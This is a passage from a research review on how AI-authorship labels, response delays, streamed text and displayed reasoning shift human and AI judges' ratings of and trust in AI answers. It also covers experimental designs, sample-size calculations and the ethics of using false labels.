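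An AI judge that receives a finished answer doesn't watch the text appear, so that effort cue can't influence it, but the answer's length still can. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, though longer answers may have been more complete. No AI judge in these studies was told how long a work had taken to make.

### Where the bias might come from

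Haverals and Martin suggest that AI judges learned from people to favor human authors. The judges' training text may often mention AI writing alongside criticism, and training on human preferences may have taught them to defer to human judgement. Sun and colleagues also cautiously suggest that preference training passes on people's reliance on labels.

In the first route, a language model learns which words tend to follow others, so if people mostly write critically about "AI-generated" prose, that label will make a critical verdict more likely. The second route is less direct, because a fixed dislike of AI authorship cancels out when raters compare two AI answers. A model could still learn the bias from their votes if, for instance, the raters preferred chatbots that were modest about AI's creativity.

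Neither route explains why the AI judges shifted more than the readers in the Queneau test. Models may treat any label in their instructions as relevant, because people rarely mention details that don't matter. Marioriyad and colleagues found that swapping the labels "2025" and "1950" moved GPT-4o's choices between factual answers by 30 points, while swapping the human and AI labels moved them by 4. A date can help a judge tell whether an answer is outdated, but the large shift suggests that these judges respond to more than authorship.

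The meaning of the label seems to matter as well. Sun and colleagues examined attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in several models. A meaningless placeholder label received more attention than either real label, but the models' scores were most uncertain under the AI label. These correlations don't show that attention to the label caused the lower ratings.

Testing the same model before and after preference training would give better evidence. If swapping the labels changed its choices before preference training, the bias probably came from the training text. If the effect appeared or grew afterwards, preference training would be the more likely source. Researchers could then train small models on text with the criticism of AI writing removed and see whether the effect shrank. They should also swap labels unrelated to AI, such as dates, to see whether the training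 changed how the models respond to AI authorship or to labels in general.

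## How labels, waiting and visible reasoning change users' trust

Researchers use "trust" to mean at least three things: rating an answer as credible, relying on it by doing what it recommends, and continuing to use the system that gave it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and argue that measuring trust doesn't show whether people rely on AI when they should.

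How people judge an AI can differ from how they use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets the claims in an AI's answer beside evidence from research papers. People said they trusted the language model less when they used the interface, but they relied on the model about as much, though 26 participants are too few to rule out a modest change. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, apparently because they found it socially easier to approach. Chen and colleagues found that users asked a chatbot fewer follow-up questions when its answers were slow, but there was no detectable drop in the votes it received.

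### When a change in trust does harm

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes trust as calibrated when people's judgements and reliance match what a system can do. By that standard, a bias harms users only when it moves their trust further from the level the system's reliability justifies. A bias in favour of a good system may help users who trust it too little.

Suppose that a chatbot is right with probability p, and that a label or display changes how often users accept its answers. Then:

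benefit = p × a − (1 − p) × k × b

Here a is the rise in the share of right answers that users accept, b is the rise in the share of wrong answers they accept, and k is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

For example, if a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a label lowers users' acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 10 percentage points, users will reject nine more right answers and one more wrong answer out of every 100. The label helps overall only if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, which may be true for drug doses but isn't for recipes.

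Even when a bias happens to bring trust to the right level, that trust is unreliable. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. People who trust a good chatbot because it pauses before answering would also trust a bad one that paused.

### A label that helped false posts

Lawmakers in China and the European Union require some AI-generated content to carry a label, partly in the hope that readers will check it more carefully. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, Lin and Zhang (2026) tested experimentally whether labels have this effect.

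In one study, 433 people in China read eight posts in the style of the social network Weibo, on food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 had written all eight. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. The survey software randomly chose which posts carried a red notice that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants knew that some posts were wrong, and they rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5.

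The table gives the estimated ratings relative to an accurate post with the notice.

| Post | No notice | AI notice | Effect of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +0.209 | 0 | −0.209 |
| False | −0.626 | +0.087 | +0.713 |

Without the notice, participants rated accurate posts about 0.84 points above false ones. With it, they rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. If people act on such ratings, the notice makes them less likely to act on accurate posts and more likely to act on false ones, so it does harm no matter how reliable the posts are or how serious a mistake would be.

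Lin and Zhang suggest that readers respond in two stages. The notice first reminds them that machines are supposed to be objective, so they check less and miss false claims. Readers who then examine the explanation rate accurate posts lower, because they think of AI as competent but cold. Lin and Zhang also suggest that public optimism about technology in China might explain why their results differ from Western ones.

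The second stage is hard to accept, since a stereotype of AI as cold should count against false posts too. A simpler explanation is that readers partly relied on the notice instead of judging the text themselves. If people rate a labelled post mainly by what they expect of AI posts, they will rate accurate and false posts about the same, as participants did in this experiment. People who think well of AI would also give fairly high ratings. This fits the results for the false posts about food, where the notice raised credibility by 1.42 points among participants with a relatively favourable view of AI and by 0.69 among those with an unfavourable one.

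The finding rests on only four false posts. Ratings rose by an average of 1.05 points for the two about food, which implies a rise of roughly 0.4 for the two about disease. The researchers also chose false posts that people in a pretest found unconvincing, so the posts' ratings had plenty of room to rise.

Other experiments have not found the same reversal. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) studied labels on AI-generated images in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. According to a press release from the science news service idw, their participants more often doubted true content with an AI label, as Lin and Zhang's did, but were also more likely to believe false content without one. Li, Yang and Yu found no significant overall effect of AI labels on credibility among 236 people. Lin and Zhang's result therefore suggests that a label can backfire, but it is weak evidence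 that labels usually do. Credibility is also only one measure of a label's effect. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that labels made little difference to how far a message moved people's opinions.

### Waiting for the first word

Waiting for an answer can make it seem more carefully considered. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Felicia Tan and colleagues had 240 Americans complete three tasks with GPT-4o. Some created things, such as a slogan for a software product, and others worked on advice, such as how to help a colleague who couldn't concentrate at home. Each answer began after a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group, and then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

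Participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9-second waits and 6.11 after 20-second waits. They rated the answers' usefulness at 6.19 after 2-second waits and 6.44 after 9-second waits. The wait made no reliable difference to whether people said they trusted the information. All three groups sent about the same number of prompts and copied text about as often.

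Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how they interpreted it. About 31% described the AI as thinking or processing, 45% said the delay had mattered little or not at all, and 14% suspected a technical problem. One participant assumed the AI needed the time because it was providing so much information.

The thoughtfulness result is stronger than the usefulness result, which had a p-value of 0.028 and would not stay significant after correcting for the seven rating questions. The tasks had no single right answer, so the experiment can't show whether a longer wait would make people more likely to accept a mistake. Because participants were paid to finish, we also don't know whether the groups that waited longer would have chosen to keep using the chatbot.

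### Five seconds of thinking

Many chatbots display text about what the model is doing while users wait. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had caused difficult feelings. The chatbot replied to each with a short suggestion.

Two of the three groups saw a panel that showed the chatbot "thinking" for five seconds before it replied. One of these groups read that the chatbot aimed to be empathetic and supportive, and the other read that it would draw on expert knowledge. The third group saw no panel.

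| Rating | No thinking | Emotional support | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |
| Desire to use it again (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.36 | 4.24 |

The expertise text raised ratings of understanding and trust compared with no panel, and the supportive text raised ratings of warmth and emotional responsiveness. The differences in competence and desire to use the chatbot again could be due to chance. Only one of the four questions behind "understanding and trust" was about trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot had understood the person's goals, needs and intentions.

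Some participants saw the thinking time as effort on their behalf. One "felt like it was working for me to solve my problem", and another said that seeing it process before responding "gave me confidence". In the group without a panel, one participant complained that the AI had "put minimal effort into its response".

Cox and colleagues had GPT-4o write the panel's thinking text from a separate prompt, which asked for a statement of the chatbot's values and told it not to describe the reply, so the panel showed none of the work behind the answer. They used the same prompt to produce the suggestions for all three groups. The display sometimes disappointed participants by raising expectations that a short suggestion couldn't meet, and one wrote that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". The groups with a panel also had to wait while it was on screen, so we can't tell how much of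 the effect came from the text and how much from the wait.

### Slow predictions from a machine

A delay can also reduce people's trust in an algorithm. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In several, participants imagined having a job such as sales officer and received forecasts from either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. Some forecasts came "immediately" and others "after a long pause".

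In the third study, participants rated the colleague's slow forecasts as much more accurate than the quick ones, at 4.85 against 3.34 out of 7. They rated the slow forecasts from the algorithm, StatCast, slightly lower than its quick ones, at 4.69 against 4.91. Participants thought both the colleague and the algorithm put in more effort when they took longer. But 81% called forecasting sales difficult for a person, and 79% called it easy for an algorithm. Forecasts that seemed to take more effort also seemed more accurate when they came from the colleague, but not when they came from StatCast.

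This can explain why people gave StatCast no credit for effort, but not why they rated it lower when it was slow. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may think a slow algorithm is faulty.

The delay affected reliance too. In the last study, 200 people saw StatCast's real predictions for twelve football matches, each with a random, made-up response time of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They then chose three predictions and earned five pence for each that came true. They picked fast predictions 63.5% of the time, although the response times had no relation to accuracy. The preference was stronger among Americans, who knew less about the English league, than among British participants. This resembles the armour experiment by Kruger and colleagues, in which people relied more on effort when they couldn't easily judge quality.

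Repeated use may make the effect larger. In another football study, each participant saw only fast predictions or only slow ones. The gap in perceived quality grew from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the twelfth.

### What perceived difficulty predicts for reasoning models

People may judge a machine's slow answers more accurate than its quick ones only when they think the task is hard for it. Efendić and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 100 people each by changing how much information a forecaster had. When the forecaster had very little, which made the forecast difficult, participants judged slow forecasts more accurate than quick ones. When the forecaster had plenty, participants judged slow forecasts less accurate in one experiment and about as accurate in the other. These results combine forecasts by people and by algorithms. The researchers found no sign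 that difficulty mattered differently for the two, but with about fifty people judging each, they could easily have missed a difference.

The idea can be written as:

effect of a longer wait on trust = extra effort inferred × credit for effort − annoyance and suspicion

The credit is positive if the task seems hard for the machine, and close to zero if it seems easy.

The waits in Tan's experiment were realistic, because today's reasoning models can take a long time to start answering. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) found that GPT-5 typically took about 1 to 2 seconds to produce its first word on multiple-choice questions at the lowest reasoning setting, and 22 to 53 seconds at the highest.

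If users' reactions to a wait depend on how difficult the task seems, they should give a model credit for taking forty seconds before a mathematical proof but see the same wait before a conversion from miles to kilometres as a fault. The credit should also shrink as models improve, because people will come to see more tasks as easy for a model. Displaying a word such as "thinking" may increase the credit by suggesting that the question was hard. Tan's results fit this account if people believe that slogans and career advice are harder for a machine than sales forecasts, but nobody asked the participants how hard they thought the tasks were.

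Users may also draw the wrong conclusion from a wait. Suppose a model answers easy questions in 2 seconds and gets 98% right. On hard questions it would get 60% right if it answered at once, but it thinks for 40 seconds and gets 80% right. The extra time helps, but the slow answers are still less reliable than the fast ones, so a user who trusts the slow answers more is mistaken. More thinking is a good sign when comparing two attempts at the same question, but it may be a bad sign when comparing answers to different questions.

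### Displayed effort as a design choice

Developers decide how much of a wait users see and what appears during it. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a research tool in which the first characters of a streamed reply typically appear within about two seconds. The whole reply takes 12.5 to 16.1 seconds to appear, mostly because the software reveals one character every 20 milliseconds.

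*Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025) argues that typing animations exploit people's habit of linking time with effort, and that chatbots finish the text before the animation begins. The second claim is wrong for ordinary streaming, but closer to the truth for a tool like Simple Chat, where the model has often finished long before the last word appears.

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing assistants might deliberately slow down the assistants' answers. They also warn of "performative deliberation", in which hesitation or slowly revealed text simulates thought and leads users to overestimate the system's competence. They recommend telling users when a product's timing is meant to influence them, or letting users control the timing.

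If the labour illusion extends to chatbots, the danger is that a company could gain as much trust from an animation that suggests effort as from checking its answers, at much lower cost. A company that did check its answers would gain little trust from doing so unless it also showed users the checking.

### The case for showing real work

Hiding all the work would also leave users worse off. When they can see the work, they may find a wrong step in a calculation, and they can stop the model early if it has misread the question.

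*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether visible reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants, 25 in each of five groups, had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

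| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

These figures are more favourable to reasoning traces than the paper's abstract, which describes them as "persuasive but not informative". People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is what a useful display should achieve. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, while arguments for and against reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so even the difference between gaps of 6.2 and 21.0 points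 could be due to chance.

Whether the one-sided argument is worth showing depends partly on how often the model is right. In the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, the argument raised acceptance by 13.6 points for right answers and 3.8 for wrong ones. At that error rate, it is worth showing under the benefit formula unless accepting a wrong answer is more than 3.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one. For a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the threshold is about 68 times, assuming that users react in the same way. These thresholds are rough because the 3.8 points could easily be off by several points in either direction.

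Visible reasoning can still mislead. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. Some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right. Palod and colleagues also point out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that the leading companies usually show users a summary of it. Sources, calculations and test results are safer to display because users can check them without knowing how the model works.

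A delay can also have an honest purpose. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, consider slowing down algorithms that help people make important decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole. For learning software, Tan and colleagues propose using the pause to ask users what they expect the answer to include. That gives people a reason to wait without suggesting that the machine is working harder than it is.

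## Experimental designs that separate the work from beliefs about it

To separate the quality of a work from raters' beliefs about its author, researchers can vary the author and the label independently. They collect works by people and by AI, then randomly assign raters to see each work with a human label, an AI label or no label.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, separated the work from beliefs about it using 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up. People wrote fifty of the pieces and GPT-4 wrote the other fifty. In the first of two experiments, 641 participants each rated five randomly chosen pieces from 1 to 5. Each participant saw either the same label on all five or no labels. The table gives the average ratings of overall quality.

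| Who wrote the advice | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Each row shows how ratings of the same texts differ when only the label changes, and each column compares the two kinds of text under the same label. A study that used only true labels would have just two of these cells, 3.64 for people and 3.91 for GPT-4. GPT-4 would lead by 0.27 points in that study, but it leads by 0.48 in the unlabelled ratings.

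### What each coefficient means

Researchers usually analyse such ratings with a regression:

rating = b₀ + b_L × label + b_S × source + b_LS × (label × source) + rater + work + error

Suppose that the label is coded as −½ for "human" and +½ for "AI", and the true source in the same way. The four labelled cells in the table then give these values:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Average of the four cells | 3.80 |
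| b_L | Average effect of an AI label instead of a human one | −0.17 |
| b_S | Average lead of GPT-4's texts over people's | +0.44 |
| b_LS | How much the label's effect differs between the two kinds of text | −0.10 |

The last coefficient is negative because the AI label lowered ratings by 0.22 points for GPT-4's texts and by 0.12 for human texts. If researchers code human as 0 and AI as 1, b_L becomes the label's effect on human texts alone, −0.12, which a reader could easily mistake for the average effect.

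The rater term accounts for some people rating more generously than others, and the work term accounts for some texts being better than others from the same source. Without these terms, the regression would treat five ratings by one person as coming from five people.

Comparison with the group that saw no labels splits the 0.17-point gap into a bonus for people and a penalty for AI. Averaged over the two kinds of text, the human label raised ratings by about 0.04 points and the AI label lowered them by about 0.13. Most of the gap looks like a penalty, but the split is very uncertain because Festor and colleagues found no significant effect of the labels in this experiment at their strict 1% threshold.

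### When balanced labels can replace blinding

The same logic works for choices between two texts. Haverals and Martin found that readers chose GPT-4's version of Queneau's story 47.8% of the time under true labels and 61.5% under swapped ones. Let q be the share who would choose it if the labels favoured neither text, and d the amount by which the labels move that share:

true labels: q − d = 47.8%

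swapped labels: q + d = 61.5%

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 2d = 13.7 points, which is the attribution bias. Averaging them gives q ≈ 54.7%, close to the 55.3% of readers who chose GPT-4's version without labels. When choices are more lopsided, researchers should do this calculation in log-odds, because a percentage can't rise above 100. Here log-odds also give 54.7%.

When labels are balanced, each text carries each label equally often, so any preference for text labeled as human-written helps both texts equally. The next table makes the same comparison for the other experiments that used all three conditions. Each figure is the share of choices that went to the AI text.

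| Judges and task | Average of true and swapped labels | No labels |
|---|---|---|
| Readers, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Online workers, rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| Online workers, news summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 57.9% | 55.0% |
| Online workers, persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| Thirteen AI judges, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 47.0% | 49.4% |
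| Fourteen AI judges, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 52.8% | 54.5% |

The two methods never differ by more than three points, even though swapping the labels moved choices by 14 to 37 points.

The largest gap, for news summaries, may be a case where balanced labels worked better than blinding. Workers who saw no labels still correctly guessed which summary was the AI's 56.9% of the time. If they acted on their guesses as they would on labels, the unlabelled share should be lower than q by (0.569 − 0.431) × d. Since d is 18.7 points, the expected difference is 2.6 points, almost the whole gap. This fits with workers being able to partly identify the AI's summaries, though chance could also produce a gap of this size.

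Balancing true and false labels does not cancel their effect if people believe the true ones more readily. Suppose that in the Queneau experiment the swapped labels had only half the force of the true ones. GPT-4's share would then be q − d with true labels and q + d/2 with swapped ones, which puts d at about 9.1 points. The average, q − d/4, would understate GPT-4's unbiased share, q, by about 2.3 points. Balancing also does not cancel any effect of having a label at all. In *Know Your Author*, stories with no byline scored 4.37 out of 7, below the average of 4.62 for stories with one. The difference may be due to chance or to the missing author line. A neutral line such as "Author: Anonymous" would keep the page looking the same for everyone.

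### Adding stated effort

The same design can separate authorship from effort if researchers also randomise a statement about how much work went into each piece. In the simplest version, raters read that a person or an AI made the work, and that it took either little effort or a lot. The regression gains two terms:

b_E × effort + b_LE × (label × effort)

If raters object to machine authorship itself, b_L should stay negative when the stated effort is the same. If they only mark down work that seems effortless, b_L should shrink towards zero and b_E should be positive. A negative b_LE would mean that raters give less credit for effort when the author is a machine, which is likely if people value care or love and doubt that a machine has any.

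Raters may not believe that an AI put in a lot of effort. In a pilot study, researchers should therefore ask raters how long they think the work took, after they have rated it.

### A test of effort against ease of reading

Voters on compar:IA may have favoured streamed answers because the answers seemed to take more work or because they were easier to read. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to find out.

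Everyone would see the same answer on the same overall schedule. For half the readers, the text would unfold at a comfortable reading pace. For the rest, most of it would appear in a burst at the end. The researchers would also tell a random half of each group that software sets the pace, whatever work the model did. They would then compare two gaps:

effect of the notice = (steady − burst, not told) − (steady − burst, told)

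| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The notice shrinks the gap, and reading comfort stays the same | Readers were inferring effort |
| The gap is as large with the notice as without it | Steady text is easier to follow |
| The notice shrinks the gap and also makes reading less comfortable | The notice itself distracted or annoyed readers |
| Neither group shows a gap | The penalty on compar:IA had some other cause, such as the speed of the whole answer |

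The second result would be weaker evidence than the first, because people may respond to visible work out of habit, even when they know the display means nothing. A notice about software might therefore fail to remove a real effort effect. Asking readers afterwards what they thought had set the pace would help.

The proposal also includes a test of whether readers' beliefs about accuracy really change. The researchers would ask readers how likely a specific, checkable claim in the answer is to be correct before asking for any overall opinion. The tags on compar:IA votes can't show whether those beliefs change.

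The experiment doesn't need to be large if the effect is as strong as it was on compar:IA, where streaming raised a text's share of decisive votes from 29% to 57%. About 95 votes in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a notice that removed the whole gap. If the notice removed half the gap, each group would need about 375 votes for the same chance.

### How many raters a study needs

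Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For a difference between two shares, the number of independent judgements in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With shares of 47.8% and 61.5%, this gives 203. For ratings, where the effect is a difference of D standard deviations, the formula is simpler:

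n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ D²

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations needs 392 judgements in each group. Both results assume that every judgement comes from a different person. If each person gives m ratings under one label, and any two of that person's ratings have a correlation of ρ, researchers should multiply n by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, differences between raters accounted for 28.6% of the variation in ratings of overall quality, so ρ is about 0.286. With five ratings per rater, the multiplier is 2.14.

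| Effect to detect | Independent judgements per group | People per group, with five ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| A shift from 47.8% to 61.5% | 203 | 87 |
| A difference of 0.2 standard deviations | 392 | 168 |
| A difference of 0.1 standard deviations | 1,568 | 672 |

The estimate in the first row is probably conservative. A generous rater gives everything high marks, but generosity can't affect a choice between two texts, so one person's repeated choices may be less alike than their repeated ratings. Haverals and Martin had about 185 people in each group, which is more than enough. Their reported confidence intervals match those calculated by treating all the choices as independent. Applying the multiplier of 2.14 would widen the margin around the 13.7 points to about ±6.6 points, and the bias would still be clear.

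In *Know Your Author*, each reader saw one story, which was labeled as human-written for 77 readers and AI-written for 83. The study had only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so its failure to find a reliable penalty for the AI label is weak evidence that none exists.

Recruiting more people helps much more than collecting extra ratings from the same person. With ρ at 0.286, five ratings from one person are worth about 2.3 independent ones, twenty are worth 3.1, and no number is worth more than 3.5.

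Showing each person both labels in equal numbers also saves money. A strict rater is then strict with both, so the strictness cancels out when the labels are compared. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 560 ratings in all, against about 1,680 when each person sees one label, assuming the label affects everyone equally. But someone who sees "human" on one text and "AI" on the next can easily work out what the researchers are testing.

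To test whether effort counts for less when a machine does the work, researchers compare two differences, each with its own error. Detecting such an interaction takes four times as many judgements as detecting a main effect of the same size.

### Too few works

More raters can't make up for a small number of works. In the same experiment by Festor and colleagues, differences between texts accounted for 19.1% of the variation in quality ratings. A researcher who compares two human texts with two AI texts may therefore find a large gap just because one of the four is unusually good.

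Suppose a study has k texts from each source and an unlimited number of raters. The comparison between sources still has a standard error, in standard deviations of the ratings, of:

√(2 × 0.191 ÷ k)

With two texts from each source, that is 0.44. Lowering it enough to detect a difference of 0.2 takes about 75 texts from each source. Most of the label experiments used far fewer.

The label's effect is easier to estimate than the difference between sources, because the same texts appear under both labels and differences in their quality cancel out. But the effect may vary from text to text, and a study with two stories can't show that it would be similar for others. Even thirty pairs of texts leave a lot of doubt about which ones are vulnerable to label bias. In the Queneau experiment, about 31 readers judged each style under each labelling, so chance alone would give the thirty estimates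 of bias a standard deviation of about 12 points, enough to explain most of the differences between styles.

### Labels that people miss, doubt or admire

In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, 288 of 931 participants (31%) could not correctly recall what the instructions said about authorship. In the second, the researchers repeated the authorship label on every page, beside a small picture of a person or a robot. The failure rate fell to 17%, and the label's effect on quality ratings grew from about 0.17 points to 0.31. The increase may be due to chance, but it suggests that an experiment can underestimate the bias if its label is easy to miss.

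The researchers dropped everyone who failed the recall question, as many do. That is risky, because the label itself can affect who fails. After the exclusions, the first experiment had 268 people in the AI group, 218 in the human group and only 155 in the group without labels, so the people left in each group may no longer be comparable. It is safer to analyse everyone in the group the draw put them in and then adjust:

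effect on people who noticed the label = effect on everyone ÷ share who noticed it

If the label lowers the average rating by 0.15 points and 75% of people noticed it, the average effect on those people is 0.20 points, assuming the label didn't affect anyone who missed it. Some people notice a label but don't believe it, so researchers should also ask participants, after the last rating, who they think really made the work.

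A label can convey more than whether a human or an AI wrote the text. In the Queneau experiment, for example, the human label included a famous name and a translator's credit, and in the poetry experiment that *Beauty Is Human* re-examines, it named a known poet. Haverals and Martin tested the reverse imbalance on AI judges, with the labels "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The judges still favoured the human label, but people might not do the same. The simplest remedy is to match the wording, as in "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and to use several versions of each label if the budget allows.

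### People who guess the purpose

Participants who suspect a study is about bias against AI may hide that bias or exaggerate it to be helpful. According to *Beauty Is Human*, the consent page for the poetry experiment described it as a study of perceptions of authorship. Even readers who saw no author's name therefore began with authorship in mind.

Researchers can describe a study in general terms, for example as one about how people judge short texts, and explain the details afterwards. Haverals and Martin asked only the readers who saw labels how often they used AI writing tools, so that the question wouldn't make the other readers think about AI.

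Researchers can also test how much a wish to please affects participants' ratings. They tell one random group that they expect AI labels to lower ratings, and another that they expect the labels to raise ratings. If the label has much the same effect in both groups, a wish to please can't explain much of that effect.

### The problem with rating everything twice

Some researchers have people rate the same works first without labels and then with them. This appears efficient, since each person serves as their own comparison. Jia, Zhang and Li (2026) used this method in *Detecting Metadata-Conditioned Response Drift in AI-Generated Visual Information Systems*, with 92 people and four images generated with Midjourney. In the second round, two of the images always carried the label "Human-labeled" and the other two "AI-labeled".

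On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by an average of 0.35 points for images labeled "human" and fell by 0.54 for those labeled "AI". Everyone saw the labels only in the second round, so any general change between rounds affects both numbers, and they don't establish that the "AI" label had the larger effect. If people rate pictures 0.1 points lower on a second viewing regardless of label, the "human" label would have raised ratings by 0.45 points and the "AI" label would have lowered them by 0.44.

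The difference between the two changes, about 0.90 points, is more trustworthy because any change common to all the images cancels out. But adding labels to pictures participants have already seen makes the study's purpose obvious. The labels also never switched between images, so the researchers can't rule out that the two "human" images just improve on a second look while the other two become dull. Jia and colleagues found the same pattern whichever image they left out, but they acknowledge that this doesn't replace switching the labels. They also didn't check how participants understood the labels, and "Human-labeled" could mean that a person had attached the label.

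A better version would give each image the human label for half the participants and the AI label for the other half. A further group would rate the images twice without labels, to show how much ratings change on a second viewing alone. Showing labels only in the first round would not work, because participants would remember them in the second. With enough participants, it is simpler to have each person rate each work once.

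### The ethics of false labels

Swapping labels deceives participants, so researchers need a good reason to do it. The usual safeguards are approval from an ethics committee, low stakes and a full explanation afterwards. *Know Your Author* had all three. The stakes are higher when the text gives medical or financial advice, because a participant might remember the advice and forget the correction.

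Researchers who use false labels can reduce the deception by warning all raters at the start that some of the information may be false. But the warning may lead raters to doubt every label, which would make the bias harder to detect. Researchers can also avoid false labels by using works that a person and an AI made together, and telling some raters only about the person and others only about the AI. These descriptions are true, but the omissions can still mislead raters, and the results would apply only to joint work.

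False labels don't belong on a public arena or in a company's everyday rating tasks. Visitors and paid raters there haven't agreed to take part in an experiment on their judgement, and they would have good reason to distrust the company's instructions afterwards.

### Removing a cue or adjusting for it

Arena operators can remove an unwanted cue, or they can estimate its effect and subtract that from the scores. Removing the cue is better when possible because it works even if nobody knows how strong the cue is, whereas adjusting the scores requires a record of the cue and a way to separate its effect from that of quality.

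The way an answer appears on screen is easy to remove as a cue, since it isn't part of the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that arenas show every answer under the same display conditions, or record how each answer was delivered and adjust for it. Arenas should record this either way, because the display may not work as intended, as happened on compar:IA. The log should include whether the answer was a stored copy, how fast the text appeared and whether the user saw any reasoning. For arenas that also want to measure the service, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the rate of follow-up questions alongside the vote scores.

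Length is harder, because an arena can't shorten an answer without changing it. The arena can only adjust for length, which may remove real quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from 3rd place to 24th, and there is no way to tell from the votes which place is right. The researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side so readers can see how much a model's position depends on presentation.

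Formatting can affect both the work and raters' beliefs about it. An arena could show both answers as plain text in a random tenth of its comparisons. If a model did much worse in those comparisons, its formatting had been winning it votes, though possibly because headings and bold type made its answers easier to use.

Adjustment is most reliable when raters are randomly assigned to see the cue. Because compar:IA chose at random between fresh and stored answers, the estimated penalty for a stored answer doesn't depend on which models write better. Length isn't assigned at random, so its estimated effect always includes some of the effects of other differences between long and short answers.

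### Building training data and evaluation studies

Jia and colleagues recommend that developers who collect preference data store the rater, the item, the label, whether the label was visible, the rating and the time. They also warn against pooling ratings from people who saw labels with ratings from people who didn't. No later analysis can separate the two sets if they were mixed without a record of who saw labels.

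If the data include answers written by people, each batch should contain human and AI answers in the same proportions for every kind of prompt. Otherwise a reward model may not separate the effect of authorship from the effect of topic. For example, if people wrote most of the medical answers, a preference for human authors could look like a preference for a medical style.

Comparing human answers only with each other, and AI answers only with each other, cancels out any dislike of machines, but it doesn't directly show how the two groups compare. Adding a constant to the score of every human answer would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, so the developer needs some mixed pairs to put both groups on one scale.

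Any bias in the mixed pairs then matters a great deal, even if they are a small part of the data, because the other pairs can't correct it. Developers should therefore hide the source in these pairs and measure how often raters still recognise it. A small separate experiment with volunteers and balanced labels could show how much recognition affects raters' choices.

The right control for an evaluation study depends on how well raters can recognise AI work. If a check after the last rating shows that they recognise little of it, removing the labels is enough. If they recognise most of it, balanced labels give a fairer comparison, provided that raters believe false labels about as often as true ones. Raters who can recognise nearly all AI work won't believe many false labels, so researchers should recruit people who are worse at recognising it, or report how far the result would move under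 a plausible range of biases.
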